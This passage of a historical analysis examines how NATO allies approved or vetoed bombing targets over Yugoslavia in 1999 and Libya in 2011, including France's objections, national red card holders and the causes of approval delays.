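Chirac claimed much more in a television interview on 10 June. Le Monde's *Kosovo : l'Europe à l'épreuve de la paix* (1999) reports him saying that France had agreed to every strike that took place and had refused a number of others, none of which happened. He added that Belgrade's bridges were still standing mainly thanks to France. He was speaking three days before the French voted in European elections, and was rebutting the charge that France had simply followed the Americans. His claim to have approved every strike is hard to reconcile with his shock on 3 April, or with the American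 missions that never appeared on NATO's order. Podgorica also shows that a French refusal could be temporary. But he may have been right that France protected more than one bridge, if Priest's sources counted only the refusal they remembered best.

Quilès and Lamy give a more restrained account, in which the French authorities sometimes altered the choices of NATO's staff and sometimes limited the ambition of the strikes. France wanted to keep Montenegro and the Belgrade area off the list, and it opposed systematic destruction. Quilès and Lamy treat this separately from the missions that France refused for its own aircraft, while Short often blurs the two in his complaints. The two deputies wrote partly to defend France against criticisms that their committee thought unfounded, and they mention Short's among the criticisms in circulation. But they also had access to classified documents,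 and they agree with the Americans about where France objected. They name no individual targets in this passage, so it does not show whether France saved one bridge or several.

### The compromise over the power grid

A government's refusal could change a strike without preventing it, as happened with Yugoslavia's electrical system. American commanders and politicians wanted to hit the system in the first week of the war, but France was opposed. According to Priest, officers from the two countries then exchanged proposals. The Americans first suggested attacking transmission lines, which would have taken days or even weeks to repair, and the French called that unacceptable.

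The Americans then offered a secret weapon, the CBU-94, which would cut the power for only a few hours. Shelton showed his French counterpart how it worked and explained that hospitals would have backup power. The French still held back, and the discussion became heated. Ralston asked them what their alternative was and whether they wanted to back away. The French finally agreed.

NATO used the weapon early on 3 May. It dropped dispensers, each the size of a tennis-ball can, by parachute over power grids and transformer yards. The dispensers released spools of treated carbon-graphite thread, which spread into a web across the equipment and short-circuited it. About 70 percent of Yugoslavia lost power, and most of the power was back within a day.

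France had objected mainly to how long civilians would be without electricity, so NATO could meet the objection by using a different weapon against the same target. Among the allies, only the United States had that weapon, the graphite bomb. Using it required the Americans to reveal a closely held secret when they suspected that allies were leaking target information.

Sources disagree about who raised the danger to hospitals. Peters and colleagues write that France opposed hitting certain transmission lines because a hospital was nearby. They cite Priest's article, but there Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, questions strikes on power lines serving a large Belgrade hospital. In a separate passage, Shelton reassures the French about backup power for hospitals in general. Peters and colleagues probably merged the two passages. Britain, which usually supported the Americans, may therefore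 have had the more specific concern.

NATO first struck the grid forty days after the war began, but France was not responsible for the whole delay. The Council had not opened the whole country to attack at the start of the war, and the allied leaders did not agree to strike targets that would disrupt electricity, water and transport for large numbers of civilians until the Washington summit in late April. Short told the Senate that he would have turned out the lights on the first night. Cohen answered such criticism by saying that NATO would never have started the campaign if some members had demanded anything other than a gradual increase in the bombing. If he was right, a NATO commander could not have attacked the grid on the first night even if France had approved.

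The limit on the damage did not last either. Three weeks after the graphite strike, France agreed to heavier attacks that cut power for days and disrupted water supplies. The mild effects of the first strike may have reassured the French, but it is at least as likely that they gave way to steady pressure. Shelton said this had happened over the party headquarters, where "persistence wore them down".

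### Five ministers and nineteen equal members

The allies managed many of their disagreements by telephone, outside the Council. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, held conference calls almost daily with the foreign ministers of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Officials called the group the "quints", and one senior American described it as a management committee. The calls continued until at least 26 May, late in the war.

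The ministers' main job was to keep their governments behind the campaign. When Lamberto Dini of Italy seemed likely to object to heavier bombing, Albright would call the German and British ministers first and arrange for them to reassure him. The group also talked Cook out of his doubts about the power lines. Germany and Italy regularly voiced their views in these calls, but Priest does not report that either had a reserved list of targets like the one Chirac obtained. Short gives a broader account, in which leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved individual fixed targets. A German minister's doubt and a French president's veto may have seemed much the same to Short, because either could leave him with a target he could not hit.

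France had more power to stop a strike than Luxembourg did, even though the Council decided by consensus. Chirac could object to one bridge in private, under an agreement that Clinton had already accepted, whereas a small country that objected in the Council was challenging a decision of the whole alliance in the middle of a war. According to Priest, all 19 ambassadors agreed in the first week to let Solana act for them on sensitive targets. He then followed the lead of the United States, Britain and France, and made sure that none of the governments complaining in public turned its complaints into an obstacle in the Council. Quilès and Lamy write that the Council regularly discussed targets, but that others seem to have prepared the decisions, and often taken them, beforehand.

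Unequal access to information widened the gap between allies. A government can object only to a target it knows about, and NATO's planners sent the casualty forecast for the party headquarters to only three of the 19 allied leaders. Quilès and Lamy add that, among the European allies, only France and Britain had enough intelligence of their own to check what they received and to trade with the Americans. France gained some of its knowledge because Rear Admiral Alain Coldefy, who commanded the French naval force in the Adriatic, refused to move his ships out of waters where American submarines wanted to operate. The Americans then had to keep those ships informed about cruise missile launches.

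The Dutch case shows how little is known about objections by smaller members. Peters and colleagues write that the Netherlands consistently opposed bombing the presidential palace in Belgrade because a Rembrandt hung on the first floor. They offer this as an example of a small country using its veto, but they do not say that Dutch opposition stopped a strike, and their source is a wartime newspaper article. It is also unclear whether the Dutch objected to any ally bombing the palace or only to using their own F-16s, although the narrower objection would not have protected the painting if another air force bombed the building.

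### Short's "red card"

NATO officers now call a national refusal a "red card", a soccer term that appears in coverage of a Senate hearing held soon after the war. The Senate Armed Services Committee (1999) listed Clark, Admiral Ellis and Short as witnesses for 21 October. *Air Force Magazine* reported that Short criticised France there for playing "the red card" to remove groups of targets in Belgrade, Montenegro and elsewhere. Tully (1999), who covered the hearing for Radio Free Europe, wrote that France had "played the red flag", so one of the reporters presumably misheard or misremembered. The magazine explained that a referee shows a red card to send a player off, which suggests that the expression was not yet familiar to its readers. Neither report shows that Short invented it.

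Short was describing a refusal that bound the whole coalition. The red card in NATO's present doctrine is much weaker, because it binds only the forces of the government that uses it.

Short objected partly because France, by his count, had flown less than 8 percent of the strikes yet could overrule the country that flew most of them. Peters and colleagues quote an official French figure of 12 percent of strike missions. France had one of the largest contingents after the American one, with about 100 aircraft by the end. Short thought the United States should have used its position as the "big dog" to make France give way, and that it had thrown away its influence by going to war believing that three nights of bombing would be enough.

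Under his proposal, leaders would approve only broad sets of targets, but they could name in advance any individual targets they wanted spared, and he would put those on a no-strike list. This would have ended the late refusals that sent aircraft home with their bombs. France would still have had a veto, since Chirac could have named the bridge over the Sava before the first aircraft took off.

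## Target approval and red card holders over Libya in 2011

Over Libya twelve years later, NATO used a system much like the one General Short had proposed. The Council approved types of target, a Canadian general approved individual targets, and each country that sent aircraft kept an officer at the air headquarters who could hold its aircraft back.

### What the Council approved

Lieutenant General Charles Bouchard commanded the whole operation from Naples. He told Canada's Parliament, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that the Council gave him tasks, mainly the embargo and the protection of civilians; rules of engagement that the member governments had approved; and target sets, meaning the types of target he could and could not strike. "They don't tell you which ones; they just tell you types," he said. These instructions came through the SACEUR, by then Admiral James Stavridis.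 Bouchard reported to his immediate superior every day, but the Council received a report only once a month, which was far too seldom for it to approve each day's bombing.

Bouchard was explaining how NATO works in general, so his remark doesn't rule out an occasional exception. But two accounts from close to the operation support him. Phinney wrote from inside the air command, and Ritchie's *UK Air Power in Operation Unified Protector, Libya 2011* summarises the Royal Air Force's official history. Both discuss the problems of the targeting staff at some length, and neither mentions any target that the Council decided.

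The Council's conditions were nevertheless strict. According to Phinney, the Council allowed no civilian casualties from NATO's weapons, and its guidance also covered damage to civilian infrastructure. Governments in 2011 did not need to review every target, because the targets most likely to divide them would seldom have met these conditions.

The allies were much less clear about what the bombing was for. Some read the UN mandate narrowly, as a duty to protect civilians from attack. Others, including Britain, thought civilians would never be safe while Gaddafi ruled. Planners therefore received only broad guidance. On 14 April ministers meeting in Berlin called for an end to attacks on civilians, a withdrawal of the regime's forces and a verifiable ceasefire. The Council did not define the conditions for ending the operation until 23 August, after rebel troops had entered Tripoli. Approving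 targets by category had moved much of the argument from particular buildings to the purpose of the war. Lieutenant General Ralph Jodice, the American air component commander, recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Divining Intent Over Libya in Unified Protector* that the participants discussed targeting and intent extensively during the first weeks and months.

Members also kept some collective control over the operation's direction. France proposed more strategic bombing, arming and training the rebels, and flying attack helicopters from ships. Ritchie writes that NATO could adopt only the helicopters, because the operation had to stay within the limits set by the Security Council and the North Atlantic Council. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar armed and trained rebels independently of NATO, and France later joined them.

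The Council authorized the campaign in 90-day mandates. Bouchard told the Canadian parliamentarians that Libyans were terrified NATO would leave when the 90 days were up. Because the Council decides by consensus, each renewal gave every member another chance to object, whether or not it had aircraft in the campaign.

### What commanders could approve alone

Bouchard approved a deliberate target by placing it on the joint prioritized target list. All deliberate strikes, and the overwhelming majority of strikes overall, also needed clearance from the air operations centre at Poggio Renatico in northern Italy, where staff checked identity, rules of engagement and collateral damage. The national representatives also had to agree, and Ritchie notes that their countries' rules of engagement varied significantly.

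For dynamic targets, the staff drew a "restricted fire line" on the map. Crews could attack on one side of it without asking anyone, provided they followed the rules of engagement, but needed approval from the air headquarters to attack on the other. In the operations room, the chief of combat operations, an intelligence officer, a legal adviser and the red card holder worked through a standard procedure and took the case to a more senior officer when warranted.

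Commanders could also tighten the rules on their own initiative, with the sort of caution that Short had resented in politicians. In October the fighting closed in on the residential districts of Sirte, one of the regime's last strongholds, and people across the coalition feared that the war would end with a major civilian casualty incident. Bouchard slowed the bombing by imposing rigid restrictions on deliberate targeting. On 14 October he decided that no organised military threat to civilians remained and took back all the authority he had delegated, so that only he could approve a strike.

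### The red card holder's work

Phinney treats "senior national representative" and "red card holder" as two names for the same officers, most of them colonels or lieutenant colonels. Each officer's refusal bound only their own country's forces. The Danish post is among the best documented. *Precision and Purpose* (Mueller 2015), a RAND history of the air war, includes a chapter by Christian Anrig that draws on correspondence with Danish air force officers. Jacobsen and Saugmann (2019), in *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare*, interviewed members of Danish red card teams. They found that countries had come to send such a team with their fighter jets, along with the mechanics.

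In Denmark, Belgium and Norway, ministers had set the limits before the red card holder saw a target, which made the system a national form of pre-delegation. Denmark's parliament voted unanimously to take part shortly after midnight on 19 March, and throughout the deployment the defence ministry and two military headquarters discussed national rules of engagement and possible caveats. Belgium's government approved its rules on 21 March and let its F-16s use every weapon they could carry. Norway acted under a royal decree of 23 March and sent red card holders to make sure the campaign met the decree's conditions.

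The Danish red card holder, a lieutenant colonel, could cancel any Danish mission at any time if he judged that it fell outside the Danish mandate or Resolution 1973, so he had to interpret a Security Council resolution on his government's behalf. For the opening phase, under American command at Ramstein in Germany, Denmark sent a team of seven: a colonel, the red card holder, a legal adviser, a planner for the air tasking order, an intelligence specialist and two officers who kept in touch with the squadron in Sicily. After NATO took over, the red card holder also took on the colonel's duties and temporary rank. Belgium kept six people at Poggio, and its red card holder also had a legal adviser.

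The red card holder and the legal adviser checked every preplanned target assigned to Danish aircraft. At first they saw a target only after it had been approved and assigned to a Danish mission, so they could raise doubts only near the end of the process. In April, the American colonel who ran the intelligence division, having met with reservations about preplanned targets, brought the national representatives into the early work of the joint targeting working group, the daily meeting that developed these targets. The representatives could then ask questions while the staff were still building the file. By the time Bouchard approved a target, the country concerned usually had its answers.

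Norwegian officers deliberated less after that, and Belgian officers gave quicker approval. Belgium kept its restrictions on certain targets, so the meetings changed the timing of its objections but not which targets it would agree to bomb. Phinney writes that the air commanders hoped to turn the red card into a "green card" by keeping everyone informed. These accounts are impressions from people who ran the system or served in it, unsupported by recorded times, and the Danish air force cleared much of what its officers told Anrig. But the improvement is easy to believe, because a question disrupts an operation far less when an analyst has just opened the target's file than when the aircraft are already fuelled.

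Countries differed in which decisions they referred home. The Danish officer could decide in the headquarters whether a mission fitted his mandate, and the Dutch government told its parliament that a red card holder had authority over every Dutch mission. Britain seems to have kept more decisions at home. Its two successive representatives at the air headquarters, Air Commodores Edward Stringer and Gary Waterfall, evidently believed that they had to refer too many issues to the Permanent Joint Headquarters in Britain "or beyond", in Ritchie's words, which presumably means to ministers. An unattributed article on the website Weapons and Warfare also reports that some targets needed ministerial approval and that targeting slowed down at times. The source is weak but consistent with Ritchie's account. Ritchie does not record how many British targets were referred home or how long the answers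 took.

For dynamic targets, the Danish red card holder stayed in the operations room whenever Danish aircraft were flying, and could answer on the spot.

When one country declined a target, planners could offer it to another. Bouchard hinted at this in a 2012 speech at the Norwegian Air Force Academy, telling his hosts, "You did some stuff the others did not want to do." He was paying a compliment and named no target, but Anrig writes in his chapter for Mueller that Denmark and Norway stood out in April for their flexibility about certain targets, which implies that other air forces were more selective. Many of these differences probably never led to a formal refusal, because planners who met with national officers every morning would soon learn which targets to give to which country.

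Reassignment was harder when several countries flew together. In one attack on a command complex in Tripoli, aircraft from four nations took part, and the Danes had to destroy a two-storey bunker underneath it. They dropped 2,000-pound bombs in pairs, the first to break through the roof and the second to pass through the hole and explode on the lower floor. If Denmark had withdrawn late, the others would have lost the aircraft assigned to the bunker. Missions combining aircraft from four to six countries became more common in the second half of the campaign.

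### Who bombed, who patrolled and who stayed away

*Evaluering av norsk deltakelse i Libya-operasjonene i 2011*, by the Norwegian government commission Libya-utvalget, counts Norway as one of eight states that attacked ground targets. That number matches the NATO members that did so: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States. It leaves out Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which also dropped bombs. Italy did not attack ground targets until late April. *Allied Air Power over Libya* (Anrig, 2014) explains that Italy had extensive economic ties with Libya and was uneasy about using force, although it lent the coalition seven air bases.

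The United States imposed the most consequential national limit. On 31 March, the first day of NATO's command, it kept its combat aircraft off ground-attack missions. The aircraft returned to those missions on 1 April to help stop an advance by Gaddafi's forces in the east, but on 7 April the United States withdrew its ground-attack aircraft. After that its crewed combat aircraft flew only against air defences or to show a presence, though it later allowed its Predator drones to fire missiles. In 1999 the United States could take over most missions that an ally refused, but it had largely given up that role over Libya.

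The Netherlands sent six F-16s that were allowed to patrol but not to bomb. In the RAND history, Anrig attributes the restriction to Dutch politics. The previous cabinet had fallen in February 2010 in a dispute over Afghanistan, and its successor was a minority government that relied on Geert Wilders's Freedom Party. Dutch pilots could defend themselves against ground-based air defences but could not seek them out to attack. When members of parliament asked whether the aircraft were collecting information to prepare strikes, ministers replied that the aircraft could gather information on both air and ground targets. From mid-May the pilots flew over land, watched front lines and suspected installations through their targeting pods, and passed what they saw to the headquarters at Poggio, which chose the targets that other countries' aircraft bombed.

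Turkey's caveat on its tankers allowed them to refuel only aircraft on Turkish missions. On 7 October Belgium had to cancel two missions because no allied tanker was available. Nobody has shown that a Turkish tanker could have refuelled the Belgian aircraft, but a caveat on a support aircraft could in principle stop another country's strike without anyone raising a red card.

Sweden flew only reconnaissance, and 16 of NATO's 28 members sent no aircraft. The most prominent of these was Germany, which had abstained in the Security Council. Anrig attributes its absence to the lasting sensitivity of military force in German politics. He can only speculate that Poland stayed out because it lacked readiness, money or political will.

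Most of these are standing limits on what a country's aircraft could do. Refusals of specific targets are much harder to find for Libya than for Kosovo in 1999, either because there were fewer or because the officers settled them quietly in the working group.

The four smaller air forces that flew F-16s show how quickly national limits can change.

| Country | Role over Yugoslavia, 1999 | Guided bombs dropped on Libya, 2011 | Deliberate and dynamic work over Libya |
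|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Dropped 271 weapons, 32 of them guided | 473 | 30% of missions deliberate, 65% dynamic, 5% air defence |
| Denmark | Air patrols, then a few strikes with unguided bombs | 923 | About half and half under American command, mostly dynamic under NATO |
| Netherlands | Dropped more than 850 weapons | None | None |
| Norway | Sent F-16s, with little political appetite for strikes | 588 | About 80% of targets deliberate, 20% dynamic |

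The Netherlands had bombed targets in Kosovo but did not in Libya, while Norway bombed only in Libya. Norway's F-16s had not been ready for precision bombing in 1999, but the Dutch pilots in 2011 had the equipment and lacked only permission. A planner could not have predicted either country's caveats in Libya from its record in Kosovo.

The Belgian percentages count missions and the Norwegian ones count targets, so they are not directly comparable. Norway's high share of deliberate targets is consistent with what it bombed, since 42 percent of its bombs fell on munitions depots and 19 percent on command facilities. Danish officers blamed NATO's schedule for the increase in their dynamic targeting. NATO took 72 hours to produce and carry out each air tasking order, which the American headquarters had done within 48, and the front lines often shifted in less time than that. Aircrews then had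 to deal with targets as they appeared, often with less suitable bombs and less efficient use of tanker aircraft.

### The same procedures in 1999 and 2011

| | Yugoslavia, 1999 | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Council's role | Approved phases of the campaign, then categories of target | Approved tasks, rules of engagement and types of target |
| Governments' review of individual targets | The United States, Britain and France reviewed sensitive ones; countries also checked their own missions | Officers at the headquarters checked their own country's missions; Britain referred some matters home |
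| Power to block a target for the whole coalition | France had it, as did the United States and Britain | No known agreement gave it to any one government |
| Limit on civilian casualties | Late in the war, the commander could approve fixed targets alone if he expected fewer than 20 | Zero allowance |
| Delay | Review above the commander often took two weeks | No comparable figure |

The biggest difference from Kosovo is that no single government is known to have had the right to veto a target for the whole coalition. France had used that power in 1999 because it wanted a more limited war than the Americans did. In 2011 French aircraft opened the bombing, and President Nicolas Sarkozy's government then pressed for more strategic targets. Britain also wanted to do more. The two European governments with the most influence over targeting therefore had little reason to block the commander's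 list, and the Council's casualty rule had already kept many contentious targets off it. The difference should not be credited mainly to better procedure, because the Libyan arrangement never had to deal with a major ally determined to protect a bridge or a power station.

In 1999, refusals sometimes reached Short when the aircraft were already in the air. Over Libya, most objections came up in the working group while the staff were still preparing the target. This improvement did not depend on the allies agreeing about the war.

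### Whether the absent states made approval faster

A strike on Libya needed national consent only from the countries whose aircraft would carry it out. Because 16 members sent no aircraft and others flew only patrols or support missions, the staff had fewer red card holders to satisfy. If Germany had sent bombers with strict rules, planners would have had to work around another set of limits. In this respect, the absent states probably made planning easier for those that took part.

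The absence of some allies from the air strikes probably had little effect on target approval. The three governments that had reviewed sensitive targets in 1999 all bombed Libya, so the states that did not take part in 2011 were not the ones that had delayed Short's target list. The absent states also kept their seats on the Council, where they could still object to a new type of target or a renewed mandate. Had Germany taken part and refused a target for its own aircraft, the staff could have asked Denmark to strike it, as they presumably did without Germany.

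Any time saved in approving targets also came with a strain on aircraft and bombs, and quick approval is of limited use when few aircraft are free to act on it. Belgium, Denmark and Norway together dropped 1,984 guided weapons. Britain dropped about 1,400, and France at least 1,140 by the end of September. Denmark nearly used up its stock, and the Netherlands, which would not bomb, gave it bomb bodies and fuzes. Norway brought its F-16s home at the end of July because, its defence minister said, such a small air force could not keep up the effort for long. The SACEUR asked the allies to do more, and Denmark went back from four sorties a day to eight.

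### Political limits and shortages of people

Much of the waiting over Libya came from staff shortages, not from governments' views of the targets. Poggio had about 94 staff, trained to police NATO's own airspace, and needed roughly 400 to run a bombing campaign. The air command never received more than 75 percent of the people it asked for, and its planners worked long days because there were too few of them for the usual round-the-clock schedule. The first legal advisers went to the air headquarters at Izmir in Turkey, which left nobody in the operations room at Poggio to advise on the rules of engagement or the damage estimates. A pilot waiting for clearance may not be able to tell whether a lawyer has objected or no lawyer is available.

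Intelligence was even scarcer. Ritchie writes that officers often had to decide whether to clear a target with far less information than they would have had in Afghanistan, and that this slowed both approval and operations. In the early weeks the command had two Predator drones for a country the size of Alaska. Other delays had more ordinary causes. Belgian F-16s could not fly at night until 13 May because of work on the runway at their Greek base. Britain planned 44 missions for its Apache helicopters but flew 22, after a portable missile nearly shot one down and Waterfall began to weigh each flight extremely carefully. The 22 missions not flown are not evidence of political objections to targets.

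Some of the shortages had political causes, though. President Obama had decided that the United States would take a supporting role, and the American intelligence feeds available at Ramstein stopped when NATO took over. Trained American staff who might have filled the gap did not arrive immediately either. The head of the intelligence division described the consequences in a blunt email, which spread through the Pentagon and helped bring support. Some governments also prevented NATO from declaring a crisis establishment, so staff kept their summer leave and peacetime overtime.

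The Council's casualty rule added to the staff's work, so governments could slow approval considerably without reviewing any targets themselves. An analyst needs more images and more hours of surveillance to show that a strike will harm no civilians than to show that it will harm only a few. Sirte had few obvious military facilities, so the staff had to establish that parts of civilian districts were serving a military function, and they often lacked the intelligence to do so.

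An episode in July best indicates which part of target approval took the time. NATO wanted to clear a path for the rebels between Misrata and Zlitan, east of Tripoli. Every target there involved buildings, and the damage estimates made ordinary dynamic attacks almost impossible. The regular clearance process had produced at best about seven deliberate targets a week over the previous month. The staff, led by British officers, then devised what they called "deliberate-dynamic" targeting. They reviewed each target as thoroughly as any deliberate one, but had it struck under the current air tasking order instead of waiting for a later one. From 18 July they could clear twice the old weekly number in a single morning, for attack within 24 hours. The Royal Air Force's monthly rate of strikes on deliberate targets tripled.

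Seven a week looks low for an alliance that destroyed thousands of targets, even allowing for dynamic strikes, so Ritchie may be counting whole sites, each with many aim points. The new procedure cannot fully explain the increase, because intelligence from inside Libya improved markedly at the same time. But Ritchie mentions no loosening of the Council's rules or of the national mandates that month. If the red card holders could accept 14 targets in a morning, their objections are unlikely to explain why the staff had been clearing only seven a week.

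## How much delay political approval caused

Staff shortages explain much of the waiting over Libya. American officers who had fought the Kosovo war blamed politicians for the delays there, and some thought political control had prolonged the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War* makes a common version of this argument, that NATO could not attack critical targets in Belgrade until many weeks into the campaign because every ally had to consent.

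GAO found good evidence that approving targets took a long time. It is much harder to show that faster approval would have ended the war sooner, because many other things also slowed the bombing.

### Aborted missions and repeated strikes

During the first week, NATO officials said that up to half of the proposed strike missions had not gone ahead because of weather and "other considerations". Lambeth, who takes the figure from a *Washington Post* article of 1 April 1999, explains that the other considerations were often allies' refusals to approve a target. He gives no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show that governments stopped close to half of the missions. His own account suggests that weather was the main cause. Laser-guided bombs need a clear view of the target, and crews had suitable conditions on only four of the first nine days. More than half of the nightly strike sorties returned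 with their bombs because of the weather. These sorties may not match the missions the officials counted, since a planner can cancel a mission before any aircraft takes off.

The figure for repeated strikes was a Pentagon estimate. Peters and colleagues write that more than 80 percent of the targets NATO struck in the first four weeks were ones it had already attacked. Lambeth counts strikes instead of targets, and writes that as many as 80 percent of the strikes in the first month hit targets NATO had attacked before. Both cite the same *Washington Post* article of 21 April. Its headline refers to bombing raids, so Lambeth's version is probably right. If so, one strike in five hit a new target, and NATO struck each target about five times on average.

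Peters and colleagues attribute the repeat attacks largely to the short list of approved targets. Lambeth agrees but also blames the slow work of preparing new targets and Clark's wish to keep bombing Serbia whatever the list contained. Some repeat attacks made military sense, because the Yugoslavs repaired some air defence sites within 24 hours and a large site could have many aim points, some of which the first attack missed. Lambeth still thinks most were pointless, and reports that aircrews complained of risking their lives "to turn bricks into powder".

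NATO could have run short of approved targets even without political delay. It used up its first 51 at a rate of 17 a night. At that pace, the opening file of 169 would have lasted ten nights even if governments had approved every target on the first day. According to Lambeth, Short's planners had identified 250 to 300 sound military targets, but Short learned that he would get only 90 because Washington and some of the allies could not stand more than two or three nights of bombing. Even 300 targets would have lasted less than three weeks at 17 a night. Political limits can therefore explain much of the repetition early in the war, but by the end of the first month NATO would have needed targets that nobody had yet prepared.

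### Whether the war ran two to three times too long

Some senior officials told GAO that the 78-day campaign had lasted two to three times longer than necessary, which implies it could have ended in 26 to 39 days. One official thought a few weeks would have been enough if NATO had adopted one of the early American plans.

These numbers are opinions, which GAO recorded without testing. Its staff asked officers what problems of doctrine had affected their units, then picked out the most common complaints. The officers had run the campaign or flown in it, so their views deserve some weight. But all of them were serving or retired military, and GAO mentions no allied minister or ambassador among its interviewees. The estimates also cover much more than target approval, because they combine the effects of all seven departures from American doctrine that GAO lists, including vague objectives, a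 poorly staffed task force and the absence of ground troops.

The officials reasoned mainly that gradual bombing had given Yugoslav forces time to adjust and may have led Milosevic to underestimate the allies. They objected more to what political leaders had decided than to how long the decisions took. Even if a government had taken only an hour to refuse to bomb the power grid in March, Short would still have been unable to bomb it.

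Hosmer (2001) gives the officials some support in *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, a RAND study of why Milosevic gave in on 3 June. He finds that most of the pressure on Milosevic came from damage to infrastructure that served both civilians and the armed forces, such as the electricity supply, bridges and factories. NATO used the vast majority of its weapons on purely military targets, but these probably mattered much less. Governments had been most reluctant to approve the targets that, on his account, did most to end the war.

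But Hosmer also concludes that Milosevic's decision depended on developments that took time. The bombing at first rallied Serbs behind their president, who might have lost power if he had accepted NATO's terms without a fight. The public mood began to change only after about a month. Milosevic also counted on Russia's support, but Russia eventually endorsed NATO's main demands, which led him to expect far heavier bombing if he refused them. Earlier attacks on the power grid might have worn down the public sooner, but they might also have made it harder for Russia to cooperate, or for the Greek and Italian governments to keep supporting a war that many of their citizens opposed. Hosmer's evidence makes it plausible that a heavier campaign would have been shorter, but it does not show by how many days.

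### A rough check on the two-week wait

GAO's more modest finding, that review above the commander often took another two weeks, is easier to check because the average wait can be calculated from the number of targets waiting and the rate at which they arrive. In a roughly stable queue, the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If a clinic has five patients waiting on average and ten arrive every hour, the average wait is half an hour. This rule, known as Little's law, also applies to target files, whether people or software produce them.

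NATO's master file grew by 807 targets over 78 days, or 10.3 a day. GAO reported that more than 150 targets were still waiting for approval at the end. Dividing 150 by 10.3 gives an average wait of about 14.5 days, close to the reported two weeks.

The match is partly luck, because GAO's two weeks refers to the extra time a target spent in review above the commanding general, and only 495 targets needed that review. If only those targets should be counted, the arrival rate falls to 6.3 a day and the wait rises to about 24 days. GAO does not specify how many of the 150 files had reached that level.

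| Targets counted | Arrivals per day | Average wait if 150 are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| All 807 added to the master file in 78 days | 10.3 | 14.5 days |
| The 495 that needed approval above the commander | 6.3 | About 24 days |
| An invented case in which 600 of the 807 arrived in the last 41 days | 14.6 | About 10 days |

The invented case shows how much the estimated delay depends on when targets arrived. NATO had no smooth system for preparing and reviewing targets until the 37th day, so a large share of the 807 probably arrived late in the war. If targets were arriving faster by then, the same 150 files would represent a shorter wait.

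The last day's queue may not have been typical either. If the 495 targets waited two weeks on average, the usual queue would have been about 89, and the 150 at the end would mean that reviewers were falling behind. Some of the 150 may also have been targets that a government never intended to approve but had not refused, which would lengthen the queue without delaying any strike that was going to happen. Lambeth also warns that the 807 targets in the master file were nominations, and that getting each one approved remained difficult until the end of the war. The calculation therefore makes a typical wait of two weeks believable, but it is too rough to distinguish two weeks from ten days or three weeks.

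A two-week wait for each target would by itself have delayed the end of the war by two weeks, not doubled its length. Suppose the staff submit ten targets a day and each waits 14 days for approval. Pilots get no new targets for the first two weeks, then ten a day, as many as with instant approval.

Approval delays do more damage when reviewers cannot keep up, and several officials told GAO that the process did not produce enough targets for the number of aircraft. Delays also do more damage when permissions for related targets arrive separately, as they did for the oil refinery. Even so, the officials who thought the war lasted two to three times as long as necessary were implying that 39 to 52 days were wasted. Waiting for target approval probably accounts for only a fraction of that, and some of the waiting took place in Washington.

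### What else slowed the campaign

Even if the allies had approved every target instantly, NATO could not have flown its May campaign in March, because it had planned for a very short war and started with a force to match. In February 1999 Clark told his planners to assume two or three days of strikes, saying "I'm only going to give you 48 hours." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Six Weeks* reports that the number of strike aircraft rose from 120 at the start to nearly 400 six weeks later. The American carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* did not join the campaign until 6 April.

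Extra aircraft would have helped little in the first days without extra targets, but a much longer target list would soon have required more aircraft.

The plan was short partly because planners expected the allies to object to a longer one and feared losing the Council's support. This was a real drawback of needing the allies' consent, but it arose before any target reached a reviewer, so a quicker review would not have removed it.

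Preparing targets took time even after permission was no longer an obstacle. France had held up strikes on the air base near Podgorica, in Montenegro. When NATO chose to attack it in mid-April, the staff had identified only half of the aim points needed to disable it. General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, told Lambeth that it took 48 hours to finish the analysis and find the aircraft. Aircraft from the *Theodore Roosevelt* hit a hardened bunker on 15 April, and others attacked the rest of the base two days later.

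The bad weather continued after the first week. On 20 of the first 35 days, it caused more than half of the planned bombing sorties to fail or never take off. Over the whole war, cloud covered at least half the sky more than 70 percent of the time, according to Pentagon figures quoted in Air Force Magazine. Only one type of bomb, the satellite-guided Joint Direct Attack Munition, could be dropped through complete cloud.

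The allies had also announced that they would not invade, so Yugoslav units could scatter and hide. The threat of an invasion would have forced them to gather and block the roads. One high-ranking official told GAO that it was not uncommon for NATO to need 15 sorties to destroy a single tank. Ruling out ground troops was a political decision too, but faster approval of targets would not have made the tanks easier to find.

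Several of these obstacles eased at the same time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Victory in Kosovo* (1999) attributes the much heavier bombing late in the war to a number of factors, including clearer weather. More aircraft had also arrived by then, and governments had agreed to a wider range of targets. The fact that the bombing worked better after governments relaxed their control therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the wider permissions and how much from the weather.

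### The quarrel between Clark and Short

Clark called success against the Yugoslav ground forces in Kosovo his "top priority", so Short would not have been free to direct the bombing as he wanted even if every government had approved his list of fixed targets.

Short argued that ten sorties over Belgrade would all hit their targets and have the effect he wanted. If the crews flew over Kosovo instead, he said, they might find a tank. If they found none, they would bomb a suspected assembly area or a barracks that the troops had left two weeks earlier, which would do nothing to stop the expulsion of Albanians. He also feared hitting refugees, who were moving along the same roads as the army.

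The two men argued during the commanders' video conferences. Once, as aircraft were about to attack the headquarters of the Serbian special police in Belgrade, Short called the target "the jewel in the crown". Clark said that for him the jewel was seeing B-52s over Kosovo. When Short said they had different jewelers, Clark replied, "My jeweler outranks yours."

Clark's priorities prevailed for most of the war, and most ground-attack sorties were spent trying to find and hit hidden troops. Lambeth considers this largely a waste of aircraft and bombs, but he thinks Clark had no choice, because the troops were committing the violence that NATO had promised to stop, and political leaders would have lost faith in a campaign that ignored the troops. Clark told the Senate that both kinds of attack were necessary. Hosmer's findings favour Short on which targets put pressure on Milosevic, although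 fear of casualties among soldiers in Kosovo did set off protests in Serbian towns that had traditionally supported Milosevic's party.

This quarrel was between two American officers and could easily have arisen in a war the United States fought alone, but the allies did influence it. Air Force Magazine reports that some of them were reluctant to attack anything except the forces carrying out the expulsions. Clark had to keep 19 governments behind the campaign, and most of them could accept bombing the Yugoslav army.

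### Cohen's reply

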